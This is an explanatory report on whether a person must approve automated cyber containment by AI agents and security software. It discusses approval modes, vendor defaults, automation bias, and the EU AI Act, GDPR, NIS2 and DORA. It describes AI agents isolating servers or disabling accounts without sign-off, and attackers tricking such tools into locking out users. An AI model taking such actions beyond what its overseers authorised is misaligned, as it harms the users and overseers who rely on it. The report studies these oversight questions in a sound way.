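# Human approval of automated cyber containment under EU rules, audits and cyber insurance

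## What is automated containment, and what does it mean for a person to sign it off?

Containment is the part of cyber defence that stops an attack from spreading once an intruder is inside. The usual steps are isolating a machine from the network, disabling a user account and blocking traffic. Containment is automated when software or an AI agent selects the steps and can carry them out itself, with or without a person's approval. An AI agent here means a program, usually built on a language model, that investigates an alert and uses other tools to act on what it finds.

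Most of this work happens in or around a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches for attacks and responds to them. The team relies on endpoint detection and response (EDR), software on each computer that detects attacks and can isolate the machine. Companies that cannot staff a SOC overnight often pay for managed detection and response (MDR), in which an outside firm monitors their systems and may act on them. EU legislators, auditors and cyber insurers all have an interest in how much control a person keeps over these actions.

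### One alert at 02:14

Suppose a company runs its payroll on a single server. At 02:14 an AI agent in the SOC receives an EDR alert that a process on that server is rewriting thousands of files and has deleted the local backups. Both are typical of ransomware, which encrypts files so that the attacker can demand payment. The agent looks up the account behind the process, finds that it logged in from an unfamiliar machine an hour earlier, and proposes isolating the server. Either the isolation runs at once and an analyst finds the result later, or the proposal waits in a queue until somebody accepts it.

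If the alert is correct, the ransomware encrypts more files and perhaps spreads to more machines every minute the alert waits in the queue. If it is a false alarm, for example because an administrator started an encryption job without telling anyone, isolation halts a healthy payroll system. This is usually a nuisance, but it becomes a serious problem the night before payday.

The main reason for acting without approval is attackers' speed. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) reports that the security firm CrowdStrike put the average time criminal intruders need to move from their first machine to a second at 29 minutes, and the fastest at 27 seconds. Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, objects in *Machine Speed is a lie* (written as MalwareTech, 2026) that attacks have spread automatically for decades and that the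 defences that work against them do not need AI.

The time the two branches take in practice varies widely. In Microsoft's published timeline of an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company, two detectors fired at 09:23:20, the software selected isolation at 09:25:02, and the machine was off the network at 09:25:28. The process took 128 seconds, most of them spent weighing the evidence, and required no action from an analyst. Microsoft chose the case to promote a new feature, so it shows what the software can do under favorable conditions. Columbus describes a much slower response to an attack in September 2026 on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a volunteer-run nonprofit. Detection took 19 minutes, the first response 19 hours, and containment another nine hours, partly because the volunteers had to assemble in person.

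Unlike in the QNET case, Microsoft's software would not have isolated the payroll server automatically, because its automatic isolation, still in preview, covers only workstations. On servers, where a mistake does more harm, the software can take other automatic actions, but a person still orders full isolation.

### What a wrong action costs

The table shows how common containment actions work in Microsoft's security suite, Defender. The details come mainly from Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device* and its overview of "automatic attack disruption", the Defender function that contains attacks in progress. Some of the drawbacks listed are inferred directly from what the action does.

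| Action | Effect | Cost when wrong | How staff reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a machine | Cuts it off from the network, except for the security service | Whatever the machine does for others stops; isolating a Hyper-V host also cuts off every virtual machine on it | Release at any time; automatic isolation also lapses after a set period. Machines behind web proxies may not recover |
| Contain a device from outside | Other protected computers refuse to exchange traffic with it | Containing a router can break connections for everyone behind it | Remove the device from containment |
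| Disable an account | The user can no longer log in | One person loses access or, with an account that programs share, several systems fail | Re-enable the account |
| Contain a user | Protected machines reject the account's connections, while the account itself stays active | Narrower than disabling, but the user still loses access to those machines | Release the user |
| Block an address | Protected machines drop traffic to or from it | Legitimate services at the same address become unreachable | Lift the block |

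Vendors disagree about whether these actions are reversible. Microsoft's overview says that a customer's security team can undo all automatic actions. *Human in the Loop SOC Design* (2026), from the MDR vendor UnderDefense, puts isolating a host and disabling an account in its "irreversible" tier, which always requires a person's confirmation. Each firm has a commercial interest in its answer, and they also mean different things by reversible. An analyst can lift an isolation with a click, but that doesn't undo the effects of the outage. If the payroll run was due while the server was unreachable, salaries are late. In the 02:14 case, how easily the isolation can be lifted therefore matters less than how long a wrong one would last before someone noticed, and what the server was due to do in that time. Encryption is even harder to undo, and without usable backups it may be permanent.

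How often containment goes wrong also matters. Microsoft claims a precision of 99% or higher for its containment actions, based on production data. UnderDefense points out that one error in a hundred becomes thousands of errors once an agent makes enough decisions, but containment is rare compared with sorting alerts. At 99%, a company whose software contains something 200 times a year would see about two wrong actions. Whether two is acceptable depends on which machines are affected, which an average precision figure doesn't show. This is presumably why Trend Micro advises customers to exclude critical machines from certain response actions, and why Palo Alto Networks' *Manage automation exclusion policies* describes a list of users, addresses and domains that automated remediation must leave alone.

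An intruder might also provoke mistakes on purpose. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports that the SANS Institute, a security training and research body, warned that an attacker could use Microsoft's function to disable every user account under certain conditions.

### Before, in advance or afterwards

A person can approve containment at different moments. Under prior approval, a named person must accept a specific action before it runs. Under pre-authorisation, a person approves a type of action in advance, and actions of that type then run without case-by-case approval. Under after-the-fact review, a person examines an action once it has run and can reverse it. The last two are often combined. For example, the head of IT might decide in March that the agent may isolate any server on which it detects mass encryption. The agent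 isolates one at 02:14 one night in June, and an analyst reviews the case at 07:30.

Engineers and lawyers often speak loosely of a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, draw a stricter distinction based on whether the process can produce its result without the person. If it cannot, the person is in the loop and works as a gate, as in prior approval. If it can, but the person can step in and change the outcome, the person is on the loop and works as a switch.

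The other two modes, pre-authorisation and after-the-fact review, let a person control the system at different times. Baum and Laux distinguish three forms of on-the-loop supervision: live, in which someone watches and can intervene before the action takes effect; delayed; and setting limits beforehand. Pre-authorisation is the third form, provided that the people who set the limits go back and revise them. After-the-fact review is close to the delayed form, which for Baum and Laux corrects how the system behaves in future. But an analyst who releases the payroll server at 07:30 also ends the present isolation, after five hours of downtime.

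Their scheme does not include an "out of the loop" category. UnderDefense uses that term for steps where people have no live role and only audit the logs. A pre-authorised isolation falls into this category if nobody looks at the case in time for a reversal to do any good.

In the live form, the agent issues an alert and isolates the server after sixty seconds unless someone objects. The analyst sees the same alert and much the same buttons as under prior approval. But if the analyst is asleep, the server goes offline, whereas under prior approval it stays connected and the encryption continues. Asking what happens when nobody answers is a quick way to tell which arrangement a company really has.

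### What the products let a customer choose

That question can be hard to answer from a settings menu, as Defender shows. Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* lists five levels for a group of devices. At "full", the software deals with threats by itself. Three "semi" levels require approval for actions on files in all folders, in core system folders only, or everywhere outside temporary folders. The fifth level is no automated response. If nobody responds to an approval request within seven days, the action expires and Defender treats it as rejected.

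Microsoft recommends the full level and has made it the default for customers who joined on or after 16 August 2020 and had not defined device groups. On the company's blog, *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* (israelcohen, 2021) announced the same change for customers who had opted into public previews. Their previous default required approval for any remediation, and the new one requires none.

Microsoft's configuration guide says that attack disruption acts on devices without manual approval even at the "semi" automation level, and that an administrator who wants to exempt a group must choose "no automated response". Yet Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* describes the strictest semi level as one where all remediation actions require approval. Most likely, the semi levels govern file clean-up, while containment follows its own rule. A company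 that intends to tell an auditor "a person approves every isolation" should test the setting before relying on its name. Switching attack disruption off altogether requires a support request with an explanation.

Vendors of general-purpose security agents start from the opposite default. CrowdStrike's *Agentic AI for the modern SOC* states that its Charlotte AI takes no automated response action unless the customer configures one, and that each action can run automatically or wait for "human sign-off". In Palo Alto Networks' *Agentic Assistant security*, actions labelled "sensitive" never run without a user's approval, and the company's *Architecting Autonomous SecOps* lists host isolation among the commands that pause for approval. The contrast with Microsoft may reflect the technology more than any view about human control, since an agent that plans its own steps is harder to vouch for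 than a single-purpose detector with a record of precision.

Other settings depend on the time of day or on who answers the phone. Darktrace, which sells network monitoring, lets customers limit autonomous response to certain times or devices, so a company could require confirmation during the day but not at night. The company says many customers begin in "Human Confirmation mode" and switch to full autonomy within weeks.

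Sophos' *MDR threat response* offers three modes. In "Notify Only", the firm's analysts report what they see and contain nothing. In "Authorize", they contain first and inform the customer afterwards. In "Collaborate", they need written authorisation before they act, but the customer can tick a box that lets them go ahead if none of its contacts acknowledges a phone call. A company that insists on prior approval but ticks this box has in effect pre-authorised containment for the nights when nobody wakes up. If it hasn't ticked the box and nobody answers the call at 02:14, the payroll server stays connected until somebody wakes up.

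### A signature and a review

Suppose the duty analyst does wake up, sees a request on their phone to isolate the payroll server, and presses "approve". The system stores the analyst's name, the time and the action. That entry is a sign-off record, which is stored evidence that a person approved an action, such as a ticket, a log entry or a signature. Some logs hold less. Palo Alto Networks describes an audit dataset that shows which agent ran which action and which user invoked it. Such records help investigators reconstruct an incident, but they don't show whether the analyst checked the evidence or just cleared a notification.

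A meaningful review is one by someone who has the information, time, competence and authority to reject the action, and who does reject wrong ones. Baum and Laux say that capacities, information and authority make a supervisor's position effective. Their example of a car that brakes by itself in an emergency, too fast for the driver to correct it, shows why time matters too.

That night, the analyst would need to see the underlying evidence and know that this server runs payroll and when the next run is due. An analyst who can read only the agent's own summary can judge whether it is consistent, but hardly whether it is true. The analyst would also need time to check the evidence before the delay itself causes damage, which may leave only a few minutes. Telling an encryption job from ransomware takes training that a general IT manager on the call-out list may lack. The analyst must also be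 free to refuse, and someone who expects blame for every rejected alert that turns out to be real, but none for approving a needless isolation, has only formal authority to do so.

Even with all of this in place, people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which is known as automation bias. Baum and Laux see a particular risk of this when the same person both operates a process and oversees it, as an analyst does when the agent needs their approval to proceed. They conclude that a person who must click "approve" on every decision but exercises no judgement is in the loop but provides no oversight. Finding out how often security staff approve in that way requires measurement.

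Conversely, an analyst may review an action without leaving any record of the review, unless the software prompts for a note. For example, the analyst may watch an automatic isolation happen, check the evidence, find it sound and leave the isolation in place.

### Who presses on the choice

Vendors push companies towards certain choices through their default settings and recommendations, as Microsoft does towards full automation. Insurers ask companies about their security before selling them cyber cover. After an attack, insurers decide whether the policy pays, including for income lost because the company switched off its own systems.

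Auditors test whether a company's controls exist and work as described, relying heavily on records. Supervisors, the public authorities that enforce the rules, can demand an explanation after something goes wrong.

Three EU laws matter most here. The NIS2 directive covers cybersecurity in essential and important sectors such as energy and health. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers banks, insurers and other financial firms. The AI Act requires effective human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, but it is an open question whether a containment agent is one of them.

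## Does the EU AI Act require a person to approve containment?

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) does not require a person to approve an isolation or an account lock before it happens. It requires human oversight only of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, and most containment tools probably aren't in that class. For any that are, the oversight rules apply from 2 December 2027. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closer to requiring a human decision, but only where software locks a person out of something that matters to them.

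The AI Act splits duties between the provider, which develops an AI system or places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. In the 02:14 case, the agent's vendor is the provider and the company with the payroll server is the deployer. An MDR firm that runs the agent for the company would probably be a deployer too.

### What Article 14 requires of the vendor

Article 14 mainly covers design. Its first paragraph, reproduced in INNOQ's *Article 14*, requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so the article does not address purely commercial losses from a needless outage. Oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build the measures into the product or specify them for the deployer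 to carry out.

The fourth paragraph lists five things the overseer must be able to do. The reference page *EU AI Act human oversight* notes that the Commission's 2021 proposal covered this in less detail. Suppose the agent guarding the payroll server were high-risk.

The overseer would first have to be able to understand what the agent can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies. If the agent often mistakes an administrator's encryption job for ransomware, the vendor would have to disclose that.

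The vendor must also enable the overseer to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The Act's wording, as reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, singles out systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions. An agent that proposes an isolation and waits for a click fits that description better than one that acts alone. The legislature therefore saw a particular risk of automation bias in the arrangement that many people would regard as the safe one.

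The duty is weak, however, because a vendor can make people aware of a bias without reducing it. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the article for concentrating on providers, which leaves design and the context of use poorly addressed as causes of the bias. It also discusses how hard the awareness requirement would be to enforce. A warning on the approval screen might satisfy the requirement, even though the analyst woken at 02:14 would still be tired and have one large button to press.

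The third ability is to interpret the output correctly. A confidence score of 0.93 would hardly be enough if the analyst couldn't tell what the score was based on.

The person overseeing the system must also be able to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use it or to disregard, override or reverse its output. For example, an analyst reverses an output by releasing a payroll server from isolation.

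The last ability is to interrupt the system through a stop button or a similar control that halts it in a safe state. It isn't clear what a safe state is for a containment agent, because stopping it halfway through an attack leaves some machines isolated and others exposed. Microsoft also requires a support request to switch attack disruption off altogether, which would be hard to reconcile with a stop button, although an administrator can exempt groups of devices without a request.

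### Supervision or a link in every decision

All five are abilities the overseer must have, and none is a duty to approve anything. An overseer can reverse an output only after the system has produced it, and a stop button is useful only while the system is running. In Baum and Laux's terms, Article 14 calls for a switch, and a gate is only one possible way to provide oversight.

The fifth paragraph of Article 14 supports this reading. It bars deployers of remote biometric identification systems, such as those that pick a face out of a crowd, from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. The legislature wrote a prior approval rule for only this category of system. If Article 14 already required approval of each action, the fifth paragraph would need only to raise the number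 of approvers from one to two. Instead, it adds the confirmation as a further measure.

One reasonable objection is that a power to override is of little use if the harm is complete before anyone can use it. In the QNET case, the machine was off the network 26 seconds after the software selected isolation. The objection is not very strong for isolation, because an analyst can lift it and the damage it causes usually grows with time. It is stronger for actions that nobody can undo, such as wiping a disk or tripping an industrial process. A provider who took the proportionality rule seriously might conclude that oversight of such actions is effective only with prior approval. Article 14 can therefore lead to an approval step for a particular dangerous action, through the provider's own risk assessment.

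Technical standards might settle such questions, but they are late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one published standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. It lists the rest as still in development.

### What Article 26 requires of the company

Under Article 26, a company that deploys a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. It must also monitor the system, keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, and tell its workers before using the system in the workplace.

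The article covers most of what a meaningful review needs. It does not mention time, unless "support" is read to include it, and it does not require a company to show that its overseers ever reject a wrong action. A company could put one well-trained person in charge of far more alerts than anyone can read and still appear to meet each requirement on the list.

The provider of a high-risk system can also make prior approval mandatory through its instructions for use, which Article 26 requires deployers to follow. If the instructions require a person to confirm every server isolation, a deployer that switches off the confirmation breaches Article 26, even though the Act itself contains no such rule.

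The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, left both articles unchanged. It rewrote Article 4, which covers every AI system, high-risk or not. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who operate such systems, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a given level. For most SOCs, this light duty is the only one about human competence in the AI Act that already applies to their containment agent.

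### Is a containment tool high-risk at all?

An AI system can become high-risk in two ways. One is through product-safety law, which applies to AI in products such as lifts and medical devices but rarely to software that protects a company's network. The other is through Annex III, an exhaustive list of uses in eight areas. Containment could plausibly fall under only two of these, point 2 on critical infrastructure and point 4 on employment.

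Point 2 covers AI systems that the provider intends as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, narrows this scope. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, safety components directly protect physical infrastructure or people and property, and components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not qualify. Examples that do qualify are water-pressure monitoring and fire-alarm control in cloud computing centres.

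The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) build on that sentence. They list several kinds of tool that fall outside point 2 because they are purely for cybersecurity, including tools that detect unauthorised access and AI honeypots, which are decoy systems that attract intruders and identify and neutralise threats in real time. The draft also excludes components designed only to prevent damage caused by third parties, a description that fits intruders well.

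For a tool to count under point 2, a member state must also have formally identified the organisation using it as critical under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. The law firm McCann FitzGerald notes in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) that the same system is out of scope when an organisation without that status deploys it. Our payroll company's tool is therefore out of scope on this ground alone, unless a member state has identified the company as critical.

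The guidelines will not bind anyone, even in their final version. The European Commission states in the draft, published on 19 May 2026, that only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. Market surveillance authorities will probably still start from the guidelines, so a company that departs from them should be ready to explain why. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a compliance vendor's guide, the Commission extended the consultation on the draft to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. None appears to have come out by early December.

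The draft also predates the July amendment, which changed the definition of "safety component". A component qualifies if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure or malfunction would endanger people's health and safety or property. Since July, fulfilling a safety function means that the provider intends the component to prevent or reduce such dangers.

The European Union made the change to keep the category narrow. A new paragraph in Article 6 removes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of things like convenience, automation and service efficiency. The next paragraph brings back any system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. The list of removals does not include cybersecurity, so the exclusion most security vendors depend on still rests on a recital and a draft. The Court of Justice has long held that a recital cannot justify departing from the articles.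 This matters little for an office network but could matter a good deal for a network that controls pumps or circuit breakers.

### Tools that reach into control systems

The guidelines contain one example close to an ordinary SOC tool, an AI system that monitors an electricity grid's communication networks, picks out suspicious traffic and alerts security staff. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, the web page that collects these examples, lists the system as out of scope because its purpose is solely cybersecurity. But the description adds that it runs independently from operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. A containment tool differs because it acts as well as alerts, and it may not be independent from operational technology.

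The fact that a tool acts on threats probably doesn't bring it into scope by itself. The honeypot in the Commission's other example neutralises threats and is still out of scope, although the comparison is imperfect because isolation takes a real machine offline and acting inside a decoy does not. Still, if a grid operator's tool wrongly isolates the payroll server, nobody is hurt and no equipment breaks. The tool has no safety purpose and its failure poses no physical danger, so it meets neither half of the definition.

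The tool might instead isolate a workstation that engineers use to control a substation, or cut the gateway between the control room and a pumping station. Its purpose is still cybersecurity, but a wrong isolation might leave operators unable to see or stop something dangerous, so the second half of the definition becomes relevant. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that this part can cover systems that at first seem unrelated to safety.

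A vendor could reply that point 2 applies to systems *intended* as safety components, and that a tool that might cause an accident is not obviously intended as one. The European Commission's draft requires a direct protective function. If a system has no such function, the draft treats the cybersecurity exclusion as decisive. Under the draft, the assessor should also consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. Many plants have mechanical valves or protective relays that work even when the control room is disconnected, and these would count in the vendor's favour.

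On the other hand, the new paragraph in Article 6 is part of an article rather than a recital, and under it such systems "shall qualify". The draft's examples are also not entirely consistent. It treats cameras, radar and drone controls that guard the perimeter of an electricity site as high-risk, although they too exist to stop third parties. An operator might reasonably question why software that keeps an intruder away from the circuit breakers is treated so differently from a camera that keeps one away from the fence. The only firm basis for the distinction is the recital's sentence on cybersecurity.

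The vendor probably has the stronger argument, but it is too uncertain to rely on when designing a product. Until the Commission or a court addresses the case, a cautious vendor would either document why a mistaken isolation in a control network could not endanger anyone, or limit the tool to sending alerts there.

The classification is clearer for a tool that goes beyond containment. A tool that detects manipulated commands and brings a turbine to a safe stop performs one of the safety functions on the Commission's list and is no longer solely a cybersecurity tool. It would be high-risk at a designated critical entity.

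The European Commission judges a system's intended purpose from everything the provider publishes, including sales material. A clause in the small print that excludes high-risk uses therefore has little effect if the brochure shows the agent being used in a control room. Providers of general-purpose agents are the most likely to have this problem, because they tend to advertise their agents as suitable for almost anything.

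### Tools that watch employees

Point 4 of Annex III covers, among other things, AI systems for making decisions that affect the terms of a working relationship or for monitoring and evaluating workers' performance and behaviour. Security software monitors employees' activity all day, and some products score each user's logins and file transfers for signs of a stolen account or an insider copying data.

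Read literally, such a product monitors behaviour. The European Commission's draft is harder on vendors than the Act in one respect, because it treats "monitor" and "evaluate" as alternatives, while the Act joins them with "and". It also gives employee risk profiling as an example of evaluating behaviour. But it excludes systems that employers deploy "purely and exclusively" to protect the company's assets and other property, or on medical or safety grounds. A tool that does nothing but score logins to catch intruders should come under that exclusion.

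A company can easily lose the exclusion. If its personnel department starts to consult the risk scores before appraisals, the system's purpose is no longer exclusively protection. A deployer who changes a system's purpose in this way can become its provider under Article 25, and would then have to meet the design duties in Article 14 as well.

Locking an account is different because it might count as a decision about the working relationship. The draft covers only significant decisions and excludes ordinary operational ones, which most likely include disabling an employee's account from 02:14 until an analyst restores it in the morning. The draft's examples of high-risk systems include a tutoring platform whose software suspends teachers for a month when their ratings fall and later removes them permanently. A security lock resembles that case only if it lasts for weeks or if the person needs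 the account to earn a living, as a courier or driver can.

### Adding an approval step does not change the class

In its draft, the European Commission says that a tool's classification depends on its intended purpose and that human involvement "has no effect" on the classification. A vendor therefore can't make a tool low-risk by adding a human click.

The Act lets a provider exempt a system on the Annex III list if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task, and the human role can help show that a task qualifies. An agent that proposes isolating a particular server would not qualify, because the draft treats a specific recommendation on a case as playing a decisive role in the decision. Splitting detection, recommendation and action among separate agents would not help either, because the Commission would assess connected agents that serve a single high-risk purpose as one system. No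 system that profiles individuals can use the exemption.

An approval step does not exempt a tool from the Act's high-risk duties. If the tool is high-risk, the step may help the provider comply with Article 14. The Act does not require human approval for tools that aren't high-risk, so a company would need another reason to add it.

### When the rules apply, and to which systems

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for systems on the Annex III list and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The stated reasons include late standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

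The rules will apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The amendment clarifies that a vendor that has lawfully sold even one copy by then can keep selling the same type and model without new obligations, as long as the design stays the same. For systems intended for use by public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

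This grace period suits a fire-alarm controller better than security software, which changes constantly. Adding detection rules is presumably not a significant change of design, but replacing an agent's core language model, or allowing an alert-only agent to isolate machines, might well be. Neither the amendment nor the draft guidelines address such updates, so a vendor that intends to rely on the grace period would be wise to record what its product could do on 1 December 2027.

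Article 14 therefore did not start to apply to SOCs in August 2026. Claims that it did are understandable, because that was the original date for the Annex III list and is still the general date on which most of the Act began to apply, as the European Parliament Research timeline shows. Recital 55 and the Commission's own examples conflict with the broader claim that SOC automation is high-risk as such. But the Act does not exempt all cybersecurity tools. Recital 55 concerns only critical infrastructure, and only tools with no other purpose. Recital 54 makes a similar exception for some biometric systems, but neither recital covers the monitoring of employees.

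### Locking a person out: GDPR Article 22

The GDPR has applied since 2018, whether or not a system is on a high-risk list. Under Article 22, a person has the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that produces legal effects for them or similarly significantly affects them. The Court of Justice treats this as a prohibition in principle, so the person doesn't have to invoke it first. Disabling an employee's account might fall under the article, but isolating the payroll server does not, because it isn't a decision about any individual.

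The leading case is the Court's SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023 (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked it how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA replied in general terms and argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would have been a gap in protection, because the agency could deny making the decision and the lender could not explain the score.

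The parallel with containment is close, though no court seems to have drawn it. Suppose an AI agent flags an account as compromised and recommends disabling it. If the analyst who approves this draws strongly on the agent's output and checks nothing, that output may be the real decision. The EU's data protection authorities had already taken a similar position in their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions, which say that a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Under the guidelines, the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, must consider the relevant data, and must do more than make a token gesture. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this standard to drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated on suspicion of fraud. It treated the deactivations as solely automated because Uber had not shown that its staff's involvement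 was much more than symbolic.

Pre-authorising a rule doesn't make a later lockout a human decision either. If the head of IT approves a rule in March and the software locks out an employee in June, nobody has considered that employee's case before the lockout. A review afterwards comes too late to make the lockout a human decision, though it may keep the effects small.

For most account locks, the size of the effect is likely to decide the question. An employee who cannot log in until 07:30 is inconvenienced, and may not notice if they were asleep. The lock is harder to dismiss as trivial when it costs a freelancer several days' pay, or when it marks an employee as a suspected thief and leads to suspension. The attack is not a defence in itself, but it is relevant to the exceptions.

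Article 22 of the GDPR permits a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards. An employee's consent is a weak basis because few employees feel free to refuse their employer. Recital 71 lists the security and reliability of a service among the purposes for which a law may authorise such decisions, but a general duty to manage cyber risk, such as the one in NIS2, probably isn't specific enough to count as authorisation. The company has a stronger argument under the contract exception if it can show that waiting for a person to approve an account lock would let the intruder use the account. It would have to justify the initial lock and, separately, each further day the account stays locked.

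If a company relies on the contract or on consent, the person has a right to human intervention, to give their view and to contest the decision. In practice, an employee locked out at 02:14 needs a way to reach someone who can review the evidence and restore access, and it has to work without the disabled account.

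## Do NIS2 and DORA favour automatic isolation or prior approval?

Neither law requires a company to have a person approve an isolation beforehand or to automate it. DORA is more favourable to automation than NIS2, because it names automatic isolation as something financial firms may use and requires them to have networks they can cut at once. Both laws require management to approve the security measures in advance. DORA's technical rules also require someone to approve an emergency change (an urgent change to an IT system made outside the normal procedure) after it has taken effect.

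### Who falls under which law

NIS2, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), mostly covers medium-sized and large organisations in the sectors it lists. Member states implement it through national laws, and Article 5 lets them set stricter rules. A company therefore has to check whether its country has added an approval requirement.

DORA is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022). Since 17 January 2025 it has applied directly to 20 types of financial firm, from banks and insurers to crypto-asset service providers. Some small firms face lighter rules. Under Article 1(2), DORA replaces NIS2's rules on risk management and incident reporting for the firms it covers.

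A bank that isolates its payroll server therefore follows DORA. But if an MDR firm isolates the server for the bank, that firm is a "managed security service provider" under NIS2, so both laws can apply to the same action. A company outside the listed sectors may fall under neither.

### What NIS2 requires of management

Article 20(1) of NIS2, reproduced on the law firm Hannes Snellman's page *Chapter IV*, requires management bodies to approve the organisation's cybersecurity measures and oversee how staff implement them. Management bodies can also be liable when the organisation infringes Article 21, which sets out what those measures must cover. Article 20(2) requires the managers themselves to be trained.

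Under Article 20, management approves the set of measures, so directors don't have to approve each isolation. A board would typically approve an incident-handling policy that allows automated containment and leave the detailed rule, such as "isolate any server that shows mass encryption", to the head of IT. This is close to pre-authorisation, though the board's approval is usually much more general than the rule the software follows.

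DLA Piper (2025) describes the result as personal accountability for members of management bodies. For organisations the directive classes as "essential", Article 32 also allows authorities to temporarily ban a chief executive from managerial functions if other enforcement measures fail. The maximum fine for these organisations must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For "important" organisations, the figures are €7 million and 1.4%.

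These threats don't clearly favour either arrangement. Liability under Article 20 depends on a breach of Article 21, which requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures, and one needless isolation is hardly a breach by itself. A board could get into trouble for letting an untested agent isolate any system, or equally for requiring prior approval when nobody is on call at night. In both cases the directors would need to show what they approved and how they followed it up, so the main effect of the liability rule is probably more paperwork at board level.

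Article 21(2)(b) of NIS2 requires incident handling, which Article 6 defines to include containing an incident. Neither article specifies who must order the containment. Under recital 51, which the reference site *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text* reproduces, governments writing their national strategies should encourage the use of AI to detect and prevent attacks, including research into "automated or semi-automated tools". Under recital 89, organisations should themselves adopt security technologies such as AI or machine learning where appropriate. A company can cite both recitals in a board paper, but they give it no new legal permission and do not address who approves containment.

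### Containment in the NIS2 implementing rules

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) is more specific. It binds only certain digital businesses:

- domain name system (DNS) service providers and top-level domain registries;
- cloud, data centre and content delivery providers;
- managed service providers and managed security service providers, which include MDR firms;
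- online marketplaces, search engines and social networks;
- trust service providers, which issue things like electronic signatures.

A hospital or an electricity company can use the regulation as a benchmark, but its binding duties come from national law.

The regulation's annex requires a documented incident-handling policy and a timely response that follows documented procedures. The response starts with containment, followed by eradication and recovery. The company must log its response, record evidence and test its procedures at planned intervals. Where appropriate, it must also review the incident after recovery.

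Two phrases in the annex come close to requiring a person. Companies must give "competent employees" the roles of detecting and responding to incidents, and must ensure that an alarm leads to a "qualified and appropriate response" in good time. This wording fits automatic isolation if competent staff designed the rule and handle the case afterwards, but one could equally read "qualified" as meaning that a qualified person has to choose the response. The annex also requires automated monitoring as far as feasible and an assessment of events against criteria the company has set in advance, which an isolation rule could use too.

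Point 6.4 of the annex sets change-management rules for modifications to systems in operation, emergency changes and configuration changes. Companies normally have to document such changes and, depending on the risk, test and assess them before making them. If an emergency prevents this, the company must document the result of the change and explain why it could not follow the procedure. Point 6.4 doesn't require anyone to approve the change, before or after. A log entry and a short standard explanation might be enough for an automatic isolation.

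ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published non-binding technical guidance on the regulation in June 2025. It gives advice and examples of evidence for each requirement, which a company can use as a practical list of what to keep. Some duties in the regulation apply only "where appropriate" or "to the extent feasible", and a company that decides such a duty does not fit its case must write down its reasons.

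### Two parts of DORA's Article 9(4)

DORA deals with isolation and with changes in the same paragraph, and the two parts seem to pull in opposite directions.

Article 9(4)(b) requires a sound structure for managing networks, using techniques that may include "automated mechanisms to isolate affected information assets in the event of cyber-attacks". Article 9(4) also requires financial firms to design network connections that they can sever or segment "instantaneously" to stop an attack from spreading.

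Article 9(4)(e) of DORA requires policies and controls to ensure that all changes to IT systems, including changes to software, hardware, firmware, systems and security parameters, are "recorded, tested, assessed, approved, implemented and verified in a controlled manner". If isolating a payroll server counts as a change, the order of the verbs suggests that it must be approved before it is implemented.

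Under point (b), automated isolation is optional ("may"), but the network must be designed so that connections can be cut instantaneously ("shall"). Because this requirement concerns the network's design, a bank whose duty manager can disconnect a branch network with one command meets it even if the manager takes twenty minutes to decide.

Other provisions make prior approval harder to operate, though. Article 11(2)(c) of DORA requires a firm to activate its containment plans "without delay". DORA's technical rules, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024), require firms to prioritise alerts so that they can handle incidents within the expected time "both during and outside working hours". A bank may require a person to approve every isolation, but it then needs someone competent available at all hours. Leaving a request pending for up to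 seven days, as Microsoft's Defender allows for its file clean-up actions, would be hard to defend.

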